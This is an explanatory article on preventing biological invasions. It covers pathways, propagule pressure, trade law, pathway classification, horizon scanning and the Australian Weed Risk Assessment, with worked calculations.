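# Preventing biological invasions before arrival: pathways, border inspection and ballast water rules

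## Background: how invasions begin and who has the power to prevent them

A biological invasion begins when people carry a species to a region it could not have reached unaided, and the species then breeds there, spreads and does damage. Zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in the 1980s in ballast water, which ships take aboard for stability and discharge in port. The Asian longhorned beetle reached North America and Europe inside wooden packing material. People deliberately brought Japanese knotweed to both continents in the mid-1800s as an ornamental and a fodder crop, according to *Primary and secondary invasion pathways* by Canavan, Avery and colleagues. Governments try to stop such species at or before the border because they can rarely remove a population once it is established.

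An alien species is one living outside its natural range because people moved it. An invasive species is an alien species that spreads and causes harm. Some ecologists don't require harm. Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (2011), call a species invasive once it has spread, though they note that the Convention on Biological Diversity and US federal law both include harm in their definitions.

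A pathway is the route or activity by which people move a species, such as shipping or the pet trade. The vector is the physical carrier on that pathway, such as a ballast tank or a pallet. The usual classification has six categories of pathway, from deliberate release to unaided spread. Canavan and colleagues also distinguish primary pathways, which bring a species across a border, from secondary pathways, which move it within the country. Regulators cover primary pathways fairly well but largely overlook secondary ones. For example, pet shops across the United States received "moss balls" of green algae from Ukraine that turned out to contain zebra mussels. Domestic deliveries spread the mussels across the country before any new population had formed.

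### Four stages, with a chance to fail at each

Invasion biologists divide invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread. Blackburn and colleagues describe barriers along the way, and a species must cross all of them to become an invader. Transport takes it over the geographic barrier, and introduction means it gets loose in the new environment. A house plant brought from overseas has been transported but is still confined by cultivation, whereas insects in cargo and larvae in ballast water don't face that barrier because nobody is confining them.

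An arrived population is established once its members survive and breed well enough to sustain it for several generations. A colony whose members breed will still die out if its numbers shrink on average. An established population must then disperse and establish itself again at each new site, under conditions less and less like those where it started. Some species multiply rapidly and spread widely but still collapse. An early failure doesn't prove that a place is safe, because a later introduction of the same species there may succeed, as starlings did in New York.

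Introduced species become invasive more often than the "tens rule" predicts. Under this rule, which ecologists long used, a tenth of introduced species establish and a tenth of those become invasive, or one in a hundred overall. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek 2018) pooled 102 tests and found that, on average, about 25% of alien plants and invertebrates and about 50% of vertebrates get through each step, so roughly 6% and 25% of introduced species become invasive. The chances also vary by place. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (NE CASC 2024), a research centre's summary of a study of more than 12,000 species, reports that 17–25% of established plants become invasive on average worldwide, with rates as high as 33% on tropical islands but only 7.2% on some continental mainlands.

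Establishment rates of this sort are probably overestimates, because many failed introductions, such as a beetle that dies on the dock, go unreported. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff and his co-authors raised this objection using records of alien birds in Hawaii and Britain, and argued that no one can test the tens rule properly without counting the failures.

### How the number of arrivals changes the odds

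A border agency cannot do much about a species' biology or the local climate. It can reduce how many individuals arrive and how often, which ecologists call propagule pressure. (A propagule is any seed, egg, larva or adult that could help found a population.) The simplest model of its effect appears in the National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter from a US report on ballast water. Suppose each arriving individual founds a population with probability q, independently of all the others. One individual fails with probability 1 − q, and N individuals all fail with probability (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

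P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at one in a thousand, halving the number of arrivals has very different effects depending on where N starts:

| Arrivals (N) | Chance of establishment | Chance after halving N | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% | 38% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 8% |

Halving the number of arrivals, N, changes the probability that they all fail to establish to its square root. With 5,000 arrivals, that probability rises from 0.7% to only 8.2%. When arrivals are few, stopping half of them removes nearly half the risk, but when there are thousands, enough remain that at least one will probably establish. To reduce the chance of establishment to 10% in the 5,000-arrival case, an agency would have to stop about 98% of the flow, letting in no more than 105 individuals. The middle row shows the largest reduction in percentage points,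 about 24, so an agency worried about one particular species might reasonably spend its money there.

Real cargo carries many species at once, each with its own N and q. In *Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment rates of biological invaders*, Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues (2014) used 13,828 border records of 444 species of bark and longhorned beetles, found in the United States and New Zealand between 1949 and 2008, as a stand-in for arrival rates. These records are an imperfect substitute because inspectors record only what they look for and find. The relationship between arrivals and establishments was again nonlinear, which fits the arithmetic. They concluded that treatments must be highly effective to cut future invasions substantially, especially if trade keeps growing.

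The formula's weak point is its assumption that each individual succeeds or fails independently of the others. Many animals need a mate, and a few scattered individuals may never meet one. This lower chance of success at low numbers is called an Allee effect. The National Academies represent it by changing the formula to P = 1 − e^(−αN^c), where α reflects each individual's chance and c is greater than 1. The curve then becomes S-shaped. Take c = 2 and scale the curve so that 1,000 arrivals again give a 63% chance. Now 100 arrivals give 1% and 50 give 0.25%, so halving a small flow removes three quarters of the risk instead of half. For species like this, partial controls on a small flow of arrivals reduce risk by a larger proportion than they would under the simple formula. But researchers have found Allee effects hard to document, and an agency would be unwise to count on one.

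The timing and location of releases also affect whether a species establishes. A second batch landing in the same place as the first can supply mates to the survivors, and several small releases close together begin to act like one large release. Spacing releases out also gives the species more than one chance to arrive in suitable weather. *Manipulating the intrinsic parameters of propagule pressure* describes an oyster experiment that held the total number of arrivals constant and varied the size and frequency of batches. Frequent small batches built starting populations more than 65% larger than rare large batches did. A harbour with regular traffic from one source port is therefore at more risk than its yearly total would suggest. However, crowding can lower each arrival's chance of establishing. The ragweed study *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive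 weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia* uses a version of the formula in which each seed's chance falls as more seeds land together.

In experiments, a species can establish from a small number of founders. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined the raw results of 11 experimental studies and found that ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 individuals. They advise that releases must fall essentially to single figures before anyone can be confident that a species will not establish. Organisms pumped into a harbour may need larger numbers because currents scatter them. The National Academies expect establishment to be much less likely in the wild than in contained laboratory experiments.

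Some researchers dispute that releasing more individuals makes a species more likely to establish. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, looked at 227 releases of two to ten birds and found no significant trend. Pairs succeeded 27% of the time and groups of ten 24%. A reply, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, reanalysed all 832 releases in the dataset and found a strong positive effect, which grew stronger after allowing for the type of bird and the location. Both findings can be true, because the number of birds released matters across the whole range but is a poor predictor between two and ten. Even so, 64 of the 227 small releases (28%) succeeded, which is an uncomfortable result for border agencies.

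### From prevention to long-term control

The options for dealing with a species narrow as it moves through the stages of invasion. The *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010), from the government of Victoria, Australia, gives the standard sequence, which starts with prevention. Eradication, the removal of every individual, is generally possible only while the species is scarce and confined to a small area. After that, managers can try to contain the species by destroying outlying infestations and keeping the core from growing. Once the species is widespread, the remaining option is long-term control, which Victoria funds only where it protects something of high value.

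Agencies draw this sequence as the "invasion curve", which plots the area a species occupies against time. The line stays low after arrival, climbs steeply, then flattens as the species fills the habitat that suits it. The four responses appear under the line from left to right. According to the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, the curve shows that eradication becomes less likely and more costly as the species spreads. Some versions add cost ratios, which need separate evidence.

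The invasion curve is useful for deciding when to act, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend. It follows one species already known to succeed, while a prevention programme has to spend money on a long list of species, many of which would have died out by themselves. The Victorian Government acknowledges that keeping out many species takes considerable resources, and it rates early eradication as almost as cost-effective as prevention. Containment, the middle stage of the curve, is also poorly defined. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment (2020)* found no clear, universally accepted definition of the term for invasive plants.

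### The legal base

National governments have the power to refuse entry to a species or a shipment. Because refusing a shipment restricts trade, trade law limits how they use this power. The main text is the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary (plant health) Measures* (1994), or SPS Agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The agreement's definitions include wild animals, forests and wild plants, and count weeds as pests, so it applies well beyond farm diseases.

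Under the agreement, each government chooses its own level of protection, which can be very strict. It must then base its measures on a risk assessment, which considers how likely a pest is to enter, establish or spread and what the biological and economic consequences would be. The measures may restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires. A measure breaks that rule only if another reasonably available measure would achieve the same protection and restrict trade significantly less. Where the evidence is insufficient, as it is for species that nobody has studied, a government may adopt provisional measures, but it must look for better evidence and review them within a reasonable time.

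The WTO can closely review the risk assessment behind a country's quarantine measures, as a dispute over New Zealand apples showed. Australia had banned the apples since 1921 for fear of fire blight, a plant disease, and in 2006 it proposed to admit them under a set of quarantine measures. New Zealand challenged seventeen of these. Lewis (2011) reports in *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* that a WTO panel found the measures lacked a sound risk assessment, and that the Appellate Body upheld this finding in 2010. Australia had argued that a panel should check only whether its intermediate conclusions fell within a range that scientists consider legitimate. The Appellate Body rejected this argument and held that a panel may not redo the science but may check each step of the reasoning from the evidence to the measure.

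A government can avoid much of this exposure by adopting an international standard, since the WTO agreement presumes that measures conforming to one are lawful. For plants, those standards come from the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC). The IPPC's *Protecting the world's plant resources from pests* describes it as a treaty to protect "cultivated and wild plants" against the introduction and spread of pests. It took effect in 1952 and had 185 parties in August 2025, according to *国際植物防疫条約（IPPC）及び国際基準（ISPM）策定プロセスについて* (2025), a briefing by Japan's agriculture ministry (MAFF). Expert groups draft each standard, a committee examines it, and the assembly of all parties adopts it as an International Standard for Phytosanitary Measures (ISPM). In March 2026, the assembly agreed to a second phase of work on e-commerce, post and couriers, to run until 2030, according to the IPPC's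 *Global plant health leaders advance standards innovation and digital trade*. The convention deals with pests of plants, so other rules are needed for species such as mussels carried in ballast tanks.

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in 2022. Its Target 6 sets a global goal for limiting invasions, which neither treaty does. According to the Convention's *Reduce the Introduction of Invasive Alien Species by 50%*, governments are to keep priority invasive species from being introduced or becoming established. For "other known or potential invasive alien species", they are to at least halve both rates by 2030. People often shorten this to a halving of alien arrivals, but the target excludes harmless alien species and calls for priority invasive species to be prevented altogether. Each country decides which species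 and pathways are its priorities.

The headline indicator for the target is the rate at which invasive species establish. Halving introductions will not necessarily halve that rate. In the 5,000-arrival example above, halving the chance of establishment would require stopping about 86% of the arrivals.

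## Finding out what could arrive and by which route

To choose its priority pathways under Target 6, a government needs consistent names for pathways and a record of which species each has carried. It also needs a forecast of which species are likely to arrive next so that it can decide which to prioritize.

### Six categories of pathway

Databases of alien species long used incompatible labels for how species arrived. DAISIE, a European inventory, had a "leisure" pathway that could cover stocking a lake for anglers, emptying an aquarium into a pond or carrying seeds home in a suitcase. In 2008 the ecologist Philip Hulme and colleagues proposed a scheme meant to work for any organism, on land or in water. They started from three mechanisms: the import of a commodity, the arrival of a transport vehicle, and spread from a neighbouring region where the species is already alien. They divided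 these into six categories and, for each, named a party that a regulator could hold responsible.

| Mechanism | Category | How the species arrives | Responsible party | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity | Release | People import it and set it free on purpose | Applicant | 8 |
| Commodity | Escape | People import it to keep, and it gets out | Importer | 12 |
| Commodity | Contaminant | It travels unnoticed in or on goods it lives on | Exporter | 10 |
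| Vehicle | Stowaway | It travels on a ship, a plane, a container or luggage | Carrier | 11 |
| Spread | Corridor | It moves by itself through a canal or tunnel | Developer | 2 |
| Spread | Unaided | It moves by itself from a place where people introduced it | Polluter | 1 |

The last column counts the 44 subcategories in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Pathways of introduction of invasive alien species, their prioritization and management* (2014), which extended the scheme and became the usual standard.

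Responsibility is easiest to assign for the pathways at the top of the table, where somebody has to ask permission before releasing anything, and is mostly theoretical for those at the bottom. British bird collectors imported the ruddy duck, an American species, in the 1930s and 1940s. It was breeding in the wild by 1952 and then flew on to France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain. For those countries, the "polluter" is a group of long-dead collectors in Britain. Corridors have an owner, but a canal may stay open for centuries after the developer has finished it. All the alien fish recorded in Cyprus came from the Red Sea through the Suez Canal, according to the European Commission's *Guidance for interpretation of the CBD categories of pathways* (2020).

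### Four cases through the decision key

The same guidance includes a decision key. The user first asks whether people transported the species or it moved by itself. If it moved by itself, the pathway is a corridor if the species travelled through a canal, tunnel or other man-made link, and unaided otherwise. If people transported it, the user asks whether they did so on purpose. A species they moved on purpose is a release if they intended it for the wild and an escape if they intended to keep it confined. A species they moved by accident is a contaminant if it is ecologically associated with the goods or organisms it travelled with, and a stowaway otherwise.

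The harlequin ladybird, for example, was imported to control aphids. People moved it on purpose and expected it to live unconfined, so it counts as a release, in the "biological control" subcategory. However, growers in Europe and North America put harlequin ladybirds in glasshouses as well as in orchards and gardens, and the guidance on glasshouses is contradictory. It recommends an escape subcategory where growers have measures in place to keep the insect in, but a few lines later it requires users to treat every biological control introduction as a release, including those in glasshouses. Under either label, a regulator can question the applicant before the insect leaves quarantine.

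An escaped pet is simpler to classify. People imported it to keep, so it counts as an escape, and someone using the key then rules out fur farms, zoos and other premises before reaching private collections. A terrapin tipped into a pond by its owner and farmed mink set loose by animal welfare activists also count as escapes, even though the releases were deliberate, because the classification depends on why people imported the animal. This suits a border agency, whose last chance to see the animal is at import. It is less helpful to anyone planning a campaign against dumping pets, because the records don't separate careless owners from deliberate ones.

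The guidance contradicts the key's own rule when it classifies beetles found in pallets. Under that rule, a species moved unintentionally is a contaminant if it is ecologically associated with the goods. Asian longhorned beetle larvae feed inside the wood, so the species should be a contaminant. Yet the guidance uses it as the example of a stowaway in packing material, a subcategory reserved for organisms that do not depend on the packaging as a habitat. This is probably because a pallet needs the same treatment whatever goods it carries, so it helps to keep packaging separate from the timber trade. But the choice puts responsibility on the wrong party, because Hulme's scheme makes the carrier responsible for stowaways, and shipping lines neither build nor treat pallets.

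A mussel larva in ballast water is easy to classify. People moved it by accident in a ship's ballast tank, and it has no link to the cargo. The carrier is the right party to hold responsible because the ship's operator decides where to fill and empty the tanks.

The codes describe journeys, so one species can have several. The zebra mussel crossed the Atlantic in ballast water, moved between lakes on the hulls of pleasure boats and reached American pet shops as a contaminant of moss balls. Each journey has a different responsible party and needs a different control.

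### Problems with the 44 subcategories

Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the introduction pathways of alien species*, concluded that the six main categories have all five properties they set out for a useful scheme, but that the 44 subcategories have few of them. Under these criteria, categories should match the level of detail in the available data, link to specific interventions, apply across different organisms and regions, be equally detailed, and be easy to tell apart.

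In a large European trial, the subcategories failed mostly for fungi and other pathogens. Pergl, Brundu and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Convention on Biological Diversity Pathway Classification to alien species*, tried to assign pathways to 4,169 species from the European Union's alien species catalogue. Specialists searched the literature for each species, cited at least one reference for every pathway they assigned and graded their confidence. Other specialists then reviewed the results. The trial found at least one pathway for 3,782 species. Of the 387 that could not be placed, 327 were fungi and other pathogens, more than half of the microorganisms in the trial. Vertebrates and plants were easier to place because people had imported many of them openly.

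The specialists struggled to separate "horticulture" from "ornamental purpose other than horticulture". The distinction is meant to be between commercial nurseries and private gardens, but a record that a shrub "escaped from cultivation" seldom shows which it came from. This matters because ornamental planting was the most common route for plants, accounting for 201 of the 434 species. "Seed contaminant", by contrast, is too broad. It covers both weeds in seed for sowing, which go straight into prepared soil, and weeds in grain for milling, most of which will never touch soil. Plant health law already treats the two trades separately, so combining them in one category does not help regulators.

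Nobody in the trial used "contaminated bait", and "tunnels and land bridges" appeared only for spread within Europe. This is weaker evidence against those labels than it looks, because the trial covered species whose older records did not translate directly into the new scheme. These two labels had hardly changed, so most of their species had already been excluded. The same selection probably makes the scheme look harder to use than it is. Ordinary records often translate directly. About four fifths of DAISIE's entries matched a single new subcategory, though only about half did in the Union's own catalogue.

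Pergl and colleagues wanted to keep the scheme but split its broadest subcategories and give each a short definition stating which neighbouring label takes precedence. Later proposals go further. According to Canavan and colleagues, a 2024 version by Faulkner and others covers every way a species can now move, with ten mechanisms in three groups: active dispersal by people, natural dispersal that human activity makes possible, and fully natural dispersal. This version properly classifies seeds washed down a river or carried by birds, which the older scheme groups under the single label "unaided".

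Canavan and colleagues distinguish arrival from later spread, but the distinction depends on whose border counts. When a longhorned beetle travels from Italy to France in firewood, that is a new arrival for the French authorities but spread within the territory for the European Union. Countries that draw the line differently will report different numbers of introductions for the same beetles.

### Ranking pathways

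Once an agency has matched species to pathways, it can rank the pathways by how many species each has brought, how much harm those species do, and whether the traffic is growing. These criteria often produce different rankings.

Escape usually accounts for the most species, largely because of garden plants, but the ranking by cost is different. Researchers have matched figures for 478 species in InvaCost, a global database of recorded invasion costs, with pathway information from other databases and the literature. From 1970 to 2020, stowaways had the highest total cost, at $144.9 billion, compared with $99.3 billion for contaminants and $87.4 billion for escapes. On average, however, a contaminant species costs $158 million a year, a stowaway $89.4 million and an escape $25.4 million. An agency that ranked pathways by species count alone would therefore focus on a category with one of the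 lower costs per species. But the figures include only measured costs, so they overrepresent pests of crops and timber relative to species that harm wildlife. Among plants, contaminants are less likely than other arrivals to cause ecological damage.

Trends matter because a total since 1800 mostly reflects how people used to behave. Bird releases increased sharply after 1860, when enthusiasts founded acclimatisation societies to "improve" the local fauna. That fashion has faded, while the pet trade has grown. The European Commission therefore recommends recording dates with every pathway, so that agencies can tell historic routes from current ones. In *Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions*, Essl, Bacher and colleagues (2015) found that at least 95% of the 196 alien species databases still online in 2014 had no assessment of how pathways had changed over time. Geographic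 coverage was also uneven, with 78 of the 238 databases they originally listed dealing with North America and only seven with Africa.

A better ranking would estimate the risk directly. Essl and colleagues list ten variables for doing this, including how often the species is present on the goods at export, the volume and frequency of shipments, survival in transit, the climate and season at the destination, how easily inspectors can spot the species, and how likely it is to get from the goods to suitable habitat. Scientists know these values for very few species, so most rankings use trade volumes instead. Trade volume is a crude substitute because customs statistics don't distinguish clean timber from infested timber.

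An agency can sometimes act on a narrow, well-understood pathway without ranking all the others. The European Union banned imports of maple trees from China for several years because they carried the citrus longhorned beetle. During nine months in 1941–42, inspectors found the African malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* seven times aboard planes flying from Africa to Brazil. Brazil then required insecticide spraying for all aircraft from Africa, which also killed insects that nobody had identified.

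### Unknown and multiple pathways

Nobody sees most accidental arrivals, so a specialist later assigns the most likely pathway, often from the habits of the species or its relatives, as Essl and colleagues point out. This reasoning can become circular. If specialists attribute soil insects to the nursery trade because such insects usually travel that way, nursery plants will rise in the ranking, and inspectors will spend more time on them and find more insects. Grading each assignment by the strength of its evidence, as in the European trial, at least lets users repeat the ranking without the guesses.

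Removing species with unknown pathways also creates a bias, because they are not spread evenly across groups of organisms. In the European trial, it would exclude more than half of the microorganisms, making the routes that carry plant diseases look safer than they are. Unaided spread is also undercounted, because Pergl's specialists expected it to be common but recorded it only where they had direct evidence. An agency should therefore publish the number of species with unknown pathways in each group beside its ranking, and check whether the ranking would change if most of them belonged to one pathway.

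Species that arrive by several pathways are hard to tally by pathway. In the European trial, ballast water was a route of introduction for 54% of the marine and freshwater invertebrates and hull fouling for 48%. These figures add up to more than 100% because species with both routes are counted twice. To avoid this, Essl and colleagues give each of a species' k pathways a share of 1/k, which keeps the total right but assumes that every route matters equally. An even split is badly wrong if ballast tanks carry nearly all the larvae and hulls almost none. The European Commission suggests marking each pathway as major or minor, which is rough but closer to what an agency needs to know.

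Multiple pathways also reduce what an agency gains by closing any one of them. Suppose a mussel has a 40% chance of establishing through ballast water over ten years, and an independent 40% chance through hull fouling. The chance that it establishes by at least one route is

1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.4) = 64%

Treating all the ballast water perfectly lowers the risk from 64% to 40%, a fall of 24 percentage points. A ranking based on ballast alone would have overestimated the fall at 40 points. Cleaning the hulls as well then removes the remaining 40 points. Hull cleaning appears to achieve more only because it came second, so an agency should assess measures that target the same species together.

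Species with several routes deserve the extra effort. Two studies of the European and global databases found that they are more likely to do ecological harm than species with only one. This may be because they arrive in greater numbers, or because harmful species are studied more, so researchers discover more of their routes.

In the European Union, the ranking has legal consequences. Within 18 months of the adoption of the Union's list of invasive species, member states must analyse how the listed species arrive and spread unintentionally. Within three years of its adoption, they must have action plans for the priority pathways. The rule requires no plan for a route that so far carries only unlisted species, however busy it is, so someone has to identify dangerous species early enough to list them.

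### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a structured forecast of which species will arrive next and do harm. Importers and regulators use screening to decide on a single proposed species, starting from an application. Horizon scanning doesn't start from an application, and it must also cover species that nobody intends to bring.

A British exercise held in 2013 became the model for later ones. Roy, Peyton and colleagues (2014), in *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, organised the work in four steps:

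1. Groups of specialists, each covering a set of organisms such as plants or marine species, compiled a long list of species that were not yet established in Great Britain. They drew on databases, the literature and their own knowledge. The lists came to 591 species.
2. The specialists scored each species for its likelihood of arriving, its likelihood of establishing and its probable impact on native biodiversity.
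3. The groups met in a workshop, where they challenged one another's scores and adjusted them so that a high-risk plant and a high-risk crab meant roughly the same thing.
4. They agreed on a final list of 93 species that posed at least a medium risk.

The quagga mussel, a close relative of the zebra mussel, received the maximum score on all three questions, and the workshop unanimously put it first. Roy and colleagues rated another 29 species as high risk and grouped them by rank. They rated the remaining 63 as medium risk and did not rank them. The ranking was meant to guide action on pathways as well as species, because closing a route shared by several high-scoring species deals with all of them.

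Organisers hold the workshop partly because scores from 1 to 5 rank species but do not measure probabilities. If an organiser multiplies the scores, a species that is certain to arrive and establish but nearly harmless gets 5 × 5 × 1 = 25, and a middling species gets 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. These similar totals do not show that the risks are similar. Discussion can correct such results and reveal that a score rests on one old paper. But a confident specialist can sway the group, and the group cannot score a species that none of its members has heard of.

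A later exercise for the European Union added a separate score for spread, because a species that establishes in one member state may not reach the others. The exercise aimed to find candidates for full risk assessment and possible addition to the Union list. Its experts cut a working list of 329 species to 66 and rated eight of those as very high risk. A new European report, *Invasive alien species horizon scanning*, came out in 2025.

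When Britain repeated its scan in 2025, Roy, Rorke and colleagues considered threats to human health and the economy as well as to wildlife (*Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*). The official summary page, *Horizon scanning*, describes the result as the 20 species most likely to become invasive in Britain over the next ten years. Because the criteria are wider, a species could enter the new list without having become more likely to arrive, so comparing the two lists is a poor way to measure whether the danger has grown.

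### How the forecasts have turned out

The British forecast correctly predicted the arrival of the quagga mussel, which was found in the Wraysbury River, west of London, in October 2014, the year after the workshop. This was fairly easy to predict because the mussel already lived in the Netherlands and had a long record of travelling by boat and in ballast water. The Asian hornet, also on the list, followed in 2016, when a beekeeper's sighting in Gloucestershire led officials to a nest, which they destroyed. The forecast of the hornet's arrival was right, but the destroyed nest did not amount to a breeding population, so forecasts of arrival, establishment and harm need separate scores.

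Famous correct predictions are a biased sample, so a fair test has to follow the whole list. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026) returned to the 2013 exercise to do this in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*. The accompanying dataset of the same title (2025) gives the arrival status of 92 of the assessed species from 2013 to 2022, which lets readers distinguish the species that arrived from the false alarms.

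Records of listed species don't show which harmful species arrived without being on the list. Finding those misses requires a separate count of every species that established in the same decade. Suppose a list has 100 species, and 20 of them arrive during a decade in which 80 harmful species arrive in total. Sixty of the 80 arrivals were not on the list, even though a fifth of the listed species arrived, which sounds respectable for a ten-year forecast. For an agency that uses the list to direct its inspectors, the 60 misses matter more than the 80 false alarms, because a missed species may cost far more than watching for one that never comes.

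The test also needs a baseline. The British specialists put 93 of their 591 candidates, or about 16%, on the final list. If they had chosen the 93 at random, they would still have listed about 16% of the candidates that later arrived. The scoring and the workshop are worthwhile only if the listed share of arrivals is well above that. Arrivals that were never among the 591 also count as misses. A longer list of candidates or a wider choice of experts might have caught them, but better scoring would not have.

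As a second check, *Multiple introductions of invasive alien species on a Mediterranean Island* (Martinou, Demetriou and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2017 and 2019 forecasts for Cyprus with later events and reports several introductions that the scans had predicted. Listed species that are still absent may yet arrive, so an assessment this early will tend to overstate the number of false alarms.

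Even a complete count is hard to interpret, because publishing a forecast can affect the results used to judge it. People look for the species on a published list, so those species are more likely to be recorded as hits. Thousands of British beekeepers know what an Asian hornet looks like, whereas an unlisted beetle may breed for years before anyone notices. But if a government tightens controls on a pathway because of the list and a listed species doesn't arrive, the forecast counts as a false alarm. To separate these two effects, an agency would have to record what it did about each listed species and when, as well as whether the species arrived.

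## Screening a species before it is imported

When a nursery or pet dealer applies to import a species, officials know what it is and who wants it, and they have time to research it before it is shipped. For plants, this review is the main chance to prevent an invasion. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) reports that people brought in 67% of Australia's established alien plants for ornament or farming.

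The best-known screening tool is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment, which Paul Pheloung and colleagues set out in full in 1999. Here, "weed" means any plant that does harm, on farms or in the wild, which includes most invasive plants. Australia has used the tool at the border since 1997 (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009, *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*). Other countries have since tested or adapted it.

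### How the Australian system scores a plant

Officials first check whether the plant is already in Australia or on an import list. If it is neither, an assessor uses published information to answer up to 49 questions about it, nearly all with "yes", "no" or "don't know". This should take a day or less. Some questions cover whether breeders have domesticated the plant, whether Australia's climate suits it, and whether it is a weed elsewhere. Others cover unwelcome traits such as spines and toxicity, and the rest cover how the plant reproduces, disperses and persists.

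Most answers add or subtract a single point, but a few are worth much more. The assessor adds up the points, and the total gives a recommendation:

| Total score | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | Accept |
| 1 to 6 | Evaluate further |
| 7 or more | Reject |

If screening is inconclusive, an importer who still wants the plant can have it evaluated further after entry, until officials can list it as prohibited or permitted.

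Water hyacinth, a floating South American plant that chokes Australian waterways, shows how the points build up. An assessor has to treat it as though it had not yet arrived, and use only its behaviour in other countries. Five answers are enough to have it rejected:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| It lives in water | 5 |
| It is a weed of natural areas elsewhere | 4 |
| It has established outside its native range | 2 |
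| It reproduces from fragments or runners | 1 |
| Water carries it to new places | 1 |
| Total from these answers | 13 |

Answers to the other questions would change the plant's total of 13 points, but it would stay in the "reject" range unless they took off at least seven. Six of the points come from its record in other countries, which counts for more when Australia's climate suits the plant. The other seven come mostly from the plant being aquatic, and would be just enough for rejection on their own. A highly domesticated crop starts with three points off.

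### How accurate the scores are

The developers tried the system on 370 plants. Six scientists scored species they knew, and the developers added plants that Australian law already listed as noxious. In a separate survey, 12 scientists rated the same plants from experience, and their ratings identified 139 serious weeds, 147 minor weeds and 84 non-weeds. The system accepted none of the serious weeds and 16% of the minor ones. It rejected 7% of the non-weeds and left 29% of all the plants undecided. The result for serious weeds slightly overstates the system's performance, because it counts an undecided weed as a success.

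The scores of serious weeds and non-weeds overlapped, so no pair of cut-offs could have sorted these plants perfectly. The developers chose to leave more plants undecided by setting the cut-off for rejection at 7 points instead of 6. A cut-off of 6 would have reduced the undecided share to 22% but doubled the share of non-weeds rejected, to 15%.

The system also worked well outside Australia. *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared tests from New Zealand, Hawaii alone, Hawaii with other Pacific islands, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. On average, the system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of non-invaders. It left many of the other non-invaders undecided rather than rejecting them. Four of the tests put undecided plants through a short second round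 of questions, which reduced the undecided share from 27% to 10% (Gordon, 2008, *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*).

*Predicting Invasive Plants in Florida Using the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, by Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, reports a test of the assessment on 158 species. The assessment accepted 73% of the non-invaders, wrongly rejected 8% and left 19% undecided.

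A test that includes many known weeds can't show importers how many of their new plants would be rejected. Gordon therefore tried the system on 100 plants that had entered the United States since 1995, using only information from outside the continental United States. The system would have accepted more than 70, left 20 undecided and rejected fewer than ten, whereas rejections in Australia approached 30%. Most of the 100 plants had not had time to show whether they would invade, so the trial could measure the burden on trade but not whether the decisions were right.

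Screening is known to work less well for aquatic plants. A plant scores five points for living in water, which brings even a harmless pond plant close to rejection before the assessor considers anything else. Gordon and Gantz (2011) examined this problem in *Risk assessment for invasiveness differs for aquatic and terrestrial plant species*, using 149 alien aquatic plants in the United States. Only 33 were major invaders, so a rule that leans towards rejecting anything aquatic would turn away many harmless species.

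Biologists have applied the same approach to animals. The Fish Invasiveness Screening Kit, or FISK, adapts the Australian questionnaire to freshwater fish, and its users also record how certain they are of each answer. Australia assesses mammals, birds and reptiles separately. Its latest round, from December 2024 to August 2025, included the polar bear, the hippopotamus and the ball python, according to PestSmart, an Australian pest management site. The Patagonian mara, a large South American rodent, received the top rating of "extreme" because it eats many kinds of food and adapts easily to disturbed land.

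### Why most rejections are probably wrong

A screening system can identify 90% of invaders and still be wrong about most of the species it rejects. This happens when the base rate, the share of proposed species that would become invasive, is low. Suppose importers propose 1,000 species and 2% of them, or 20, would become invasive. A test that rejects 90% of invaders and 10% of harmless species will reject 18 of the 20 invaders, but also 98 of the 980 harmless species. Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the accuracy of the test, gives the chance that a rejected species really is an invader:

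(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 16%

About five in six rejections are therefore mistakes. But only two of the 884 species the test accepts are invaders, so screening reduces the chance that an imported species is an invader from 2% to about 0.2%.

Nobody knows the true base rate. Published estimates for plants run from 0.01% to 17%, and a review in 1999 settled on 2% as the likeliest value. With the accuracy of the test unchanged, the results vary enormously:

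| Base rate | Where the figure comes from | Rejections that are right | Harmless species rejected per invader rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Likeliest value in the 1999 review | 16% | 5.4 |
| 5.4% | All plants introduced to Australia | 34% | 1.9 |
| 17% | Highest published estimate | 65% | 0.5 |
| 77% | Weeds among the 370 plants in the original test | 97% | 0.03 |

The last row shows why the early tests looked impressive. More than three quarters of the plants were weeds, so even a random rejection would have been right more than three quarters of the time. Lonsdale uses the base rate to reconcile ecologists who report high accuracy from screening with those who, following the ecologist Mick Crawley, call attempts to predict invasions futile. Both groups can be right, because a test may recognise most weeds and still give a poor prediction for the next plant proposed for import.

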